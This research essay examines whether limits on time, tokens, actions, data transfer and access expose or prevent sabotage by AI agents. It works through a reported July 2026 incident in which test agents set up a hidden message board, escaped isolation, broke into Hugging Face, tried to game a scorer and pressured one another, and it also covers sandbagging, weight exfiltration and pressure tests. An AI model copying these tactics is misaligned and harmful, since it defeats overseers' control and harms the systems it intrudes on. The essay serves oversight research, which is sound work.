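If the monitor can automatically suspend the agent within a minute of an alarm, it stops the agent in the first four rows, and the time limit is needed only for whatever the monitor misses. But every false alarm then interrupts honest work. At one false alarm per thousand commands, the monitor would suspend an agent working at Meyers' rate three times in a two-hour session.

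The operator can also lengthen *P* directly, by delaying when the agent's work takes effect. If the shop releases the new login page three days after the session, a team as slow as DIVD's has time to detect the flaw, meet in person and remove it with more than a day to spare, if the monitor finds it at all. Deleting a backup takes effect at once, unless the operator keeps deleted files recoverable for a week or so. In both cases the delay helps the monitor far more than the session limit does. Holding each change for an extra day would improve the shop's chance of catching the flaw more than cutting the agent's session from two hours to one.

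## What do limits on compute, actions and data transfer change?

Time limits do little to restrain an agent that works many times faster than a person. Operators can instead limit its tokens, actions, data transfer and access. These limits mostly prevent harm. They expose it mainly when it requires far more of a limited resource than honest work does, as when a worm contacts thousands of new machines or a thief copies a terabyte of model weights.

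### Token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how a compute limit affects simulated cyberattacks by AI models. Its longest tests are cyber ranges, imitation company networks that a model must break through step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

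AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that no earlier model had completed.

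On AISI's shorter tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In an example from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so an operator who halved the larger budget would lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%.

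Large cuts to the token budget limit what a model can do. With 50 million tokens, a current frontier model succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 14 hours. With 2.5 million, it achieves that rate only on tasks that take about two hours. But this is an average, and some long tasks need few tokens. Mythos Preview used no more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt to solve all six of AISI's tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, and it succeeded on every attempt.

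The coding agent at the online shop has two million tokens. If it needs 1.5 million per hour of expert work, the minimum rate on The Last Ones, its budget covers about 80 minutes. That is enough to repair a login and add a few bad lines of code, but far too little for a 32-step attack. The budget therefore prevents ambitious harm, at least until a newer model can do the same work with fewer tokens.

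These results don't show that a small budget makes an agent easier to detect. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the models had no reason to avoid them at any budget. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Comparing alerts per completed step on such a range, with budgets of 30 million and 100 million tokens, would directly test whether a smaller budget makes detection easier.

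*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, suggests that such a test would be worth running. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 51%. The newer model is better at attacking but not much better at hiding, though these scores don't show whether a smaller budget would make either model worse at hiding.

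Tight token budgets also keep honest agents from finishing some tasks. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. It is also hard to predict how many tokens a task needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares token use on 500 coding tasks with experts' ratings of their difficulty. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. An operator who set that average as the budget for every quick task would still cut off one in 15 of them. This variation also makes heavy token use a poor sign of sabotage, because an agent planting a flaw may use fewer tokens than an honest agent that got stuck.

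Some runs that a token cap cuts off would have failed anyway. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per successful run falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An operator could reasonably set the cap where that cost is lowest. On an easy task, though, that cap would leave the agent plenty of tokens for other activity.

A dollar cap can be even looser. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a $10 cap allows about 12 million tokens with Opus and 840 million with DeepSeek.

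### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A compute limit might also expose an agent by forcing it to plan in text that a monitor can read. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. To reason for longer, it normally writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. An agent that can do little reasoning without those steps has to write out a complicated plan.

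*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) measured how well 14 models answer questions without written reasoning, extending work begun by Ryan Greenblatt. It compared the models' success on 43 sets of questions with how long people take to answer them. GPT-5.5 answered questions that take a person about three minutes with 50% reliability, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Ward and colleagues thought three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction, but probably not to plan a long-term bid for power.

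They expected the horizon to reach about seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that the new model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

That estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 question sets, and few of the rest were long enough to show its limit. A direct fit to the short-answer questions gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of questions lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. At 80% reliability, the same fit gives a minute and a half, which may be the more relevant figure for an agent that has to get its plan right the first time.

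Capping how much reasoning an agent can write limits its planning, but also gives the monitor less to read. In one test, GPT-6 Astra looked for sabotage in records of other agents' work. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read both the agents' reasoning and their actions, but only 54% when it saw just the actions.

If those rates held in practice, 1 in 100 finished acts of sabotage would escape a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, and 46 in 100 would escape one that doesn't. A budget so tight that agents stopped writing out their reasoning would therefore have to prevent about 98% of sabotage to make up for the missed detections. The real gap may be smaller. Astra judged each record without writing out any reasoning first, and would probably do better on the actions alone if it could. A scheming agent might also keep its intentions out of its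 written reasoning, in which case reading that reasoning would help the monitor less.

### Slowing a worm down

The best evidence that a limit can expose an attacker comes from a defence against computer worms. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, while a normal one mostly returns to machines it contacted recently. He proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines, which he called a virus throttle.

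Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a throttle that keeps a list of the last five machines contacted. It lets connections to those machines through at once. It puts all other connections in a queue and releases one destination per second. If the queue reaches a length of 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

A worm that tries *r* new machines per second adds *r* entries to the queue each second while the throttle removes one. The queue therefore reaches 100 after about 100/(*r* − 1) seconds. The formula closely matches what Twycross and Williamson's team measured with a test worm at different speeds:

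| New machines tried per second | Predicted time to stop the worm | Measured time | Connections that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 |

The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after a single connection. Without throttles, Nimda took about 20 minutes to infect all 16 machines on a test network. Throttling half the machines or fewer didn't slow it. With throttles on 12 machines, it reached only about half the network in that time, and with throttles on all 16 it didn't spread at all.

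The throttle barely affected normal use. Williamson and his colleagues reported in Virus Bulletin (2003) that three people worked behind one for two months without noticing the delays. About 98% of their connections went through without delay, and the longest delay, five seconds, occurred once in more than 80,000 connections. Because the throttle delays connections instead of refusing them, a short burst of normal activity waits a second or two, while a worm's connections pile up in the queue.

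A worm that tries one new machine per second never builds up a queue, so it can contact 86,400 machines a day without the throttle delaying it. Williamson and his colleagues acknowledged that slow viruses would get through, and left them to other defences. The throttle exposes fast worms because they keep trying to exceed the limit. An AI agent may instead notice the delays and slow down, in which case the throttle reduces its speed without exposing it.

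The throttle also depends on honest programs rarely contacting new machines. Web crawlers and network scanners normally contact many, so a throttle would treat them as worms. It would do the same to a research agent that opens hundreds of websites. The shop's coding agent may need only a handful of destinations, so its operator could set a very tight limit.

An agent can evade a rate limit by working slowly, but it can't evade a cap on total actions that way. Suppose the shop allows 300 commands for the whole job. A person who spends ten seconds on each can review all of them in 50 minutes. Without the cap, a two-hour session at Meyers' command rate would take more than eight hours to review. So the cap can help expose sabotage by making a complete review practical, even if the agent never hurries.

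A total cap of 300 commands ends legitimate jobs that need more, whereas a rate limit would only slow them. Commands also vary in how much they do, since a single command can run a long script. And if the count resets with each session, an agent gets another 300 commands whenever it gets a new session.

### Data that has to leave

Anthropic uses a similar idea to protect its model weights. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included what Anthropic called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker with deep access would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected.

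Anthropic was still using the controls in February 2026. It wrote in its risk report that month that they would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy out its own weights and more likely that employees would catch the attempt, for example by noticing a job that used an unusual amount of outbound bandwidth.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the transfer limit is 10 gigabytes a day. An agent stealing the weights would need 100 days to stay within the limit. To finish in one day, it would have to transfer 100 times the limit, which would be easy to detect. A time limit pushes an agent to work faster, while a data limit makes it either spread the theft over many days or transfer data at a conspicuous rate.

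The risk of the long stay depends on the baseline hazard. At 1% a day, the defenders have a 63% chance of discovering the thief within 100 days. At 0.01% a day, which is more plausible for an agent with legitimate access, they have only a 1% chance. Mandiant's cases showed that human spies often stay hidden that long. Lowering the limit to one gigabyte a day would stretch the theft to 1,000 days, by which time the model would probably be out of date, so the limit would again work by prevention rather than detection.

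Such a limit needn't inconvenience honest users much if they mainly want text. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes holds about 2.5 billion tokens. Backups and large datasets may need exemptions, and a thief could use each one. Anthropic also reported that setting up the controls had a benefit apart from the limit itself. The company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

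Unusual data transfers have already exposed some AI agents. On 25 July 2026 AISI began a cyber-range test in which agents had internet access, and some of them went beyond the networks they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July through security monitoring, rather than through a cap on transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events. It was trying to complete the exercise and showed no sign of hiding from AISI. The case shows that data transfers can expose an agent that isn't being careful, but even then detection took up to three days.

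Bandwidth limits do little to stop small transfers. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long and infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes. A daily limit of 10 gigabytes would allow more than 26 million copies.

### Access that expires

Passwords and access keys are small too, so operators often make them expire, perhaps after an hour or a day. Operators can also wipe the machine an agent works on and restore a clean copy, which removes any tools an intruder has left there. In both cases the intruder has to repeat part of the break-in, which gives somebody another chance to notice. If a monitor has a 2% chance of detecting each theft of a key, an intruder who has to steal a new key every day for 30 days has a 45% chance of being detected at least once, compared with 2% if one stolen key works for the whole month.

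An AI agent usually doesn't have to steal a key, because its operator issues a new one for each session, so renewal is routine and exposes nothing. Expiry still prevents the agent from using its access after the job ends, and it also matters if the agent depends on someone else's key.

In AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another company's agent had left in public view. An expired token would have been useless. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few human contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used the models for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026, after which Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes. If the keys had expired daily, the contractors might have had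 to exploit the flaw twenty times instead of once. Neither case shows whether anyone would have noticed the repetition.

Resets may also force an agent to record its plans where others can read them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a plan that has to outlast that window must be stored somewhere. Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could pass a complex plan to other sessions only through channels such as code and internal messages, which are in plain text and are watched by staff or automatic monitors. Anthropic's automatic review of Claude Code covered at least 10% of prompts from most users. If the review picks 10% of prompts at random, a plan that appears in 20 prompts has an 88% chance of being reviewed at least once.

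This is a good argument about large plans that spread to many sessions, although Anthropic hadn't tested its automatic monitors end to end. The argument depends on how often the plan appears, not on whether the agent is in a hurry.

Resets make honest agents lose their place. An agent on a long job has to save notes and read them back, and it may repeat work that the notes left out. The operator also has to store logs elsewhere, or each reset will delete the evidence along with the intruder's tools. Resets would not remove the flaw in the shop's login page, because it is in the shop's code and not on the agent's machine.

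### One wrong line

A flaw in a login page can be a single line of about 20 tokens, or 0.001% of the coding agent's budget. The agent can add it in an edit it has to make anyway. No extra data leaves the shop, and the agent needs no access beyond what the job requires. Even if the operator tightened every limit until there was barely room for an honest repair, the agent could still add the bad line.

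Choosing where to put a flaw may take more effort than writing it. Anthropic rates hidden flaws meant to help a future misaligned model as highly complex sabotage. An agent has to find a place where a flaw would matter and reviewers would miss it, and that search could use tokens and leave traces in its reasoning. But the coding agent has to study the login page to repair it, so it can do much of the search as part of its assigned work. If it can also do reasoning that would take a person 15 minutes without writing anything down, it may not need to write out the rest of the search.

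Sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work, is simpler still. Anthropic describes sandbagging on safety research as low in complexity, though it would have to happen very often to cause a catastrophe. It considers monitoring only a weak safeguard. When the motive and method are both obvious, a model might sandbag without reasoning about it, so a monitor would have nothing to find. Anthropic estimated in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to build a particular experiment or safeguard. It wasn't confident it could detect the slowdown by comparing research areas, because they differ so much in difficulty.

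A more capable monitor may help here. In the September 2026 tests, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra as the monitor raised the share of sandbagging caught from 18% to 73%, and the share of sabotage caught in a separate coding test from 90% to 100%. The false alarm rate was 1.5% throughout. Both tests used staged examples.

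## How did budgets shape the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Large budgets gave agents with impossible tasks time to find one another and look for ways to cheat. Small budgets also contributed, because agents with little left to lose took risks for the others. Neither effect seems to have helped OpenAI notice the agents. Because the agents shared their notes, capping each agent's budget did little to constrain the group.

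### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they all installed software through the same package store, Artifactory.

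Agents had already misused the store during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking for it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Other agents found such notes and left their own, using the store as a message board.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help | Nothing known |
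| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff got an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the store, which went down | Over the next two days, staff found that agents had taken it over, and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Started a new message board | Nothing known |
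| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Nothing known |
| 13 July | Copied Hugging Face's source code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | Staff got an alert and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | None reported | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

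The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. Within hours they had found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check their method. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. But OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

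The accounts differ on some dates and times, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI puts the first entry on the new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. The agent that started the board learned to create entries about seven hours before it used one to ask for help, which would explain the gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuilt store under 8 July, but the technical report shows it back online early on 6 July.

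Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder spreading through its systems "over a weekend". That fits OpenAI's dates, since 11 July was a Saturday. The timeline in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* begins on 9 July, but that day's entry covers the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment and their preparations.

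### Large budgets and impossible tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw.

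OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. To measure the most its models could do, it had given some of them far more reasoning tokens than its products allow. Some agents could run for days.

A larger budget gives an agent more chances to find the board. If a stuck agent has a 1% chance of finding it each hour, it has about a 10% chance over 10 hours and a 63% chance over 100. Smaller budgets would have kept many agents from finding the board and prevented some of the harm, but they wouldn't have made the agents that still found it easier to spot.

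Task difficulty may explain part of the pattern, though. An agent with an easy task finishes after using few tokens, while an agent with an impossible one can continue until its budget runs out. The agents that used the most tokens were therefore also likely to be the ones with the most reason to cheat. Separating the effect of budget from that of difficulty would require giving agents different budgets for the same impossible task.

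OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, joined the board. A large budget and a hopeless task made this behavior more likely but not inevitable. An agent that recognises a hopeless task could also just stop, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for doing so, which would make the unused part of a large budget less dangerous.

### A successor with a larger budget

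The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived, said it had a much larger remaining budget and asked for the first agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings and projects.

The successor organised hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 agents picked at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the successor. It also saved time by relying on its predecessor's checks.

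PHASEONE10841's budget limited how long that agent could run, but its project could continue after the agent stopped. A two-hour limit on the online shop's coding agent would fail in the same way if the agent could leave notes for the next session.

Work also passed between agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had stolen the key six days before.

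The rebuild on 6 July erased every message in the store, but that didn't stop the agents either. They were creating entries again about 19 hours after the first of the new runs in Wijk and colleagues' data. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and found that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels. What a model learns in training remains after a reset erases the agents' notes.

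### Agents with little left to lose

The agents wanted to know some things that a lone agent could not learn, whatever its budget. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never observes the scoring. A group can get around this if one member takes a risk to inform the others. Agents wrote scripts that would send information about the scoring to the board after their own run had ended, even though this could break the scoring and make them fail their task.

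Most of the early volunteers were near the end of their budgets. Several set off their own scripts by mistake and apologised to the board for the false alarms. This partly supports the idea that agents short of time make conspicuous errors, although only other agents are known to have noticed these.

The successor later told long-running agents to recruit others that had little budget left. One recruit, helped by a dozen or more agents, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Another agent had warned it that a wave of resets was about to interrupt everyone's work, and had persuaded agents to speed up their plans. The wave didn't come when predicted, and Wijk and colleagues report no sign that the rush alerted anybody at OpenAI.

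Other volunteers lost their runs. One agreed to a test that might crash its machine and announced what it was about to do. Its transcript ends just after the test, before it reported back. During another risky experiment, seven agents stopped within five minutes. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. An operator could have noticed a cluster like that, but only by looking at many runs together.

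A small remaining budget didn't always lead agents to take more risks. Minutes before submitting, the agent that came up with the scoring scripts deleted its own. It had estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and the chance of any benefit at less than 5%. By contrast, an agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run for an experiment, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

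These two agents' expectations about their own tasks explain their choices better than their budgets do. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing, joining an experiment that has a 20% chance of ruining its run lowers its chance of passing by 18 percentage points. For an agent with only a 2% chance of passing, the drop is 0.4 points. A shrinking budget often lowers an agent's prospects, but many agents thought they had already spoiled theirs by looking at a flag they weren't supposed to have, so an operator who watched only for runs nearing their limit would have missed them.

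Agents also pressured one another. One agent that had promised to sacrifice its run tried to delay doing so for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others, and the agent apparently went ahead.

OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. It dropped its objection when a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. In the reasoning that OpenAI quotes, the agent welcomed the permission and didn't mention the deadline, though the deadline may still have cut short its doubts.

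In a third case, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and carried on when it received none. The agents that might have objected had no realistic chance to do so. A time limit shorter than the operator's response time creates the same problem.

### The morning most of the agents stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone.

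Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that something outside the agents shut them down than that their budgets ran out. Two batches that had started at different times stopped together, and the investigators found no agents discussing a shared end point beforehand. They don't know what the outside cause was, and they didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm that the agents had stopped mid-task.

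Whatever the cause, the effect was much like a sudden time limit on most of the group. According to noze's daily counts, taken from Hugging Face's timeline, actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The loss of so many agents probably explains much of this drop, but the remaining agents also had less reason to continue because the attack had found little that would help fool the scorer.

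The agents that kept running still did serious damage. They copied Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, more than 23 hours after many others had stopped. They could use the access and notes that those agents had left behind. The limit halved the pace of the attack within a day, but the agents kept their access until Hugging Face revoked it.

### One time limit, many agents

In the earlier hazard model, a two-day limit raised a lone intruder's chance of detection from 18% to 41%. Now suppose that *n* agents share the same *W* actions equally, and that each works for *T* days. If the monitor judges each agent alone, it sees a pace of only *W*/*nT* actions a day. Adding up the hazard over all the agents and all the days gives

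*H* = *a*(*nT*) + *bW*ᵖ(*nT*)¹⁻ᵖ.

This is the single-agent formula with *nT* in place of *T*. If finding any one agent exposes the group, five agents limited to two days each have the same 18% chance of detection as one agent working for ten days.

Pooled monitoring, which evaluates the activity of many agents together, removes this advantage. The monitor covers all 50 actions a day, as it would with a single hurried agent, so the chance of detection returns to about 41%. If each extra agent adds its own risk of detection, the chance is 45%.

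Adding copies eventually backfires for outside intruders, but much less for AI agents with legitimate access. The table uses a two-day limit and the low baseline hazard given earlier for such agents, 0.0001 a day.

| Agents sharing the work | Chance of detection if judged alone | Chance of detection if judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 5 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 2% | 40% |

Splitting the work helps the agents only if detection depends on pace. If *p* = 1, every action carries the same risk at any speed, so five agents gain nothing by working slowly, and their extra presence makes detection more likely. With the earlier numbers for that case, the chance of detection over two days rises from 11% for one agent to 18% for five.

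The agents also have to coordinate, which takes work. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. They duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and argued over shared machines. If each of the five agents in the original example had to send 20 messages on top of its share of the work, and those messages were as conspicuous as the rest of its work, the group's chance of detection would rise from 18% to 39%, compared with 41% for a single agent that did everything itself.

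Pooling is also harder than in the model, because adding up suspicious activity across agents also adds up their ordinary variation. In the earlier example, an honest agent's daily number of commands has a standard deviation of 20. If five misbehaving agents evenly split 100 extra commands over two days, each is 0.7 standard deviations above normal, and their combined total is 1.6 above. One agent hiding all 100 would be 3.5 above. If the monitor pools 10,000 agents and only these five are misbehaving, the excess shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to detect.

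The monitor therefore needs a way to choose which agents to group. In July it could have grouped them by the shared store they used. The part of the store that held the message board contained about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues checked only a sample, but they thought that less than 5% of the entries, excluding the messages themselves, looked like normal use, which is abnormal enough to notice without subtle statistics.

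### Noise that nobody recognised

OpenAI's agents were very conspicuous. They overloaded a service until it went down, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until 68 days after the agents' first message.

People noticed parts of it. An OpenAI team saw both the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found that ExploitGym agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, other responders found that agents had taken over the store. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of the message board.

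In Schwartau's terms, detection came no later than 27 June and the response took another 22 days. More noise from the agents would have done little to shorten that delay, because their activity had already been detected. The staff still had to decide whether it was dangerous. They had asked the agents to hack things as part of a test, so an agent probing a network could look as if it was just doing its job.

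Hugging Face had an easier decision to make because it had no reason to expect strangers to run commands on its servers. It cut the agents off between two and three days after they first got in. It detected them by having a language model sort through security data and then correlating the signals, a form of pooled monitoring. Hugging Face recognised that the actions from many short-lived machines were part of a single campaign, though it still didn't know whose agents they were.

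After Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to get some stolen credentials revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

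Even on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alert to stop the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine in the cluster.

OpenAI says it has since deployed AI models that monitor agents' reasoning, and that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and no such monitor was running on these tests. But OpenAI improved its monitors at catching this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch the next attack.

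Paging the staff would also have achieved little if they had again decided to let the run continue. Another of OpenAI's changes addresses that failure more directly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### How much does this say about scheming?

The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people. A scheming agent that cared about its operators' suspicions would presumably avoid crashing a shared service or posting appeals for help where staff could read them. It would therefore probably be less conspicuous than the agents in this incident.

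The case is also discouraging for operators who hope that one agent will report the others. Among the 1,200 agents on the board, Wijk and colleagues' search found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If the agents had decided independently, that would put the chance of any one of them reporting below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence. Copies of the same model don't decide independently, so a different model might behave quite differently, but in this case extra agents added almost no risk that one would report the others.

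The evidence about budgets has serious gaps. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators took some time to notice mistakes these agents made, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Some agents in the incident had also tampered with records of their own actions, although the cases found were small tests.

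OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The details it removed included the sizes of the budgets, so outsiders can't tell how large a "large" budget was or check how risk-taking changed as budgets ran down.

The investigators also could not rerun the research model with different budgets, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Switching to ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold, but OpenAI gives no comparable figure for a smaller budget.

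## Would a scheming agent under tight limits take risks or wait?

A scheming agent under a tight limit would probably wait if it expected a looser one later, and act at once if it expected its operators to replace it before then. People who argue that limits expose schemers leave out both responses, because they assume the agent would attempt the same sabotage at the same time under any limit. Researchers have tested whether pressure makes models break rules, but mostly rules that hindered their assigned work. There is much less evidence on waiting, because an agent that waits behaves like an honest one.

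### Forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 12 language models would use a forbidden tool to finish a task. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a role, a task and two simulated tools, either of which would complete the task. One tool is safe, and the instructions warn the model not to use the other, which involves something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, work on biological or chemical weapons, or an AI copying itself.

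The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the model didn't cause it. The model has up to 12 turns in each of 13 rounds. Every round after the first begins with a message pressuring the model to finish, and each message is more insistent than the last. A run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or finishes all 13 rounds without using it.

Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure. Under time pressure, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour. Under resource pressure, the model receives warnings that its processing power, memory and bandwidth are running out, until it has one tool call left. Self-preservation messages threaten to restrict or replace the model. The table shows how often models used the forbidden tool.

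| Model | Before any pressure | Time pressure | Resource pressure | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 45.3% |

Time and resources were the two most effective kinds of pressure on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all 12 models, though, the six kinds had similar effects, with averages between 42.8% and 49.0% and an overall average of 46.9%.

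Repetition may account for much of the rise. The baseline covers only the first round, while the other figures cover all 13. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, regardless of pressure, it would use it at least once in about 46.5% of full runs. The actual figure was 46.1%. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached 77.8%, so repetition can't fully explain that model's rise.

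Rounds aren't fully independent, because a model that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again, so repetition should matter less than this calculation implies. The timing of o3's forbidden calls also suggests that pressure had some effect. It made 20% of them before the first pressure message and 35% in the round right after it. But o3 had to spend part of the opening round gathering information, which left it fewer turns to misbehave. Sending the scenarios' neutral messages through all 13 rounds would show how much the pressure added.

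Besides setting a deadline, the time-pressure messages warn of disastrous losses, offer extra resources and demand progress reports as often as once a second. A simple two-hour limit set by an operator includes none of these additions.

The models weren't scheming either. They used the forbidden tool openly to finish their assigned task, and when asked, they said in more than 99% of cases that the rules didn't allow it. Still, the results suggest that a limit can raise the chance that an agent misbehaves. If a tight limit doubles that chance, the operator is worse off unless the limit also at least halves the chance that each attempt succeeds unnoticed.

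### Cheating on hard tasks

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave little weight to benchmarks of this kind and relied more on incidents from real use and its own difficult tests. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions on hard tasks, either to finish them or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious action by an agent to gain long-term power.

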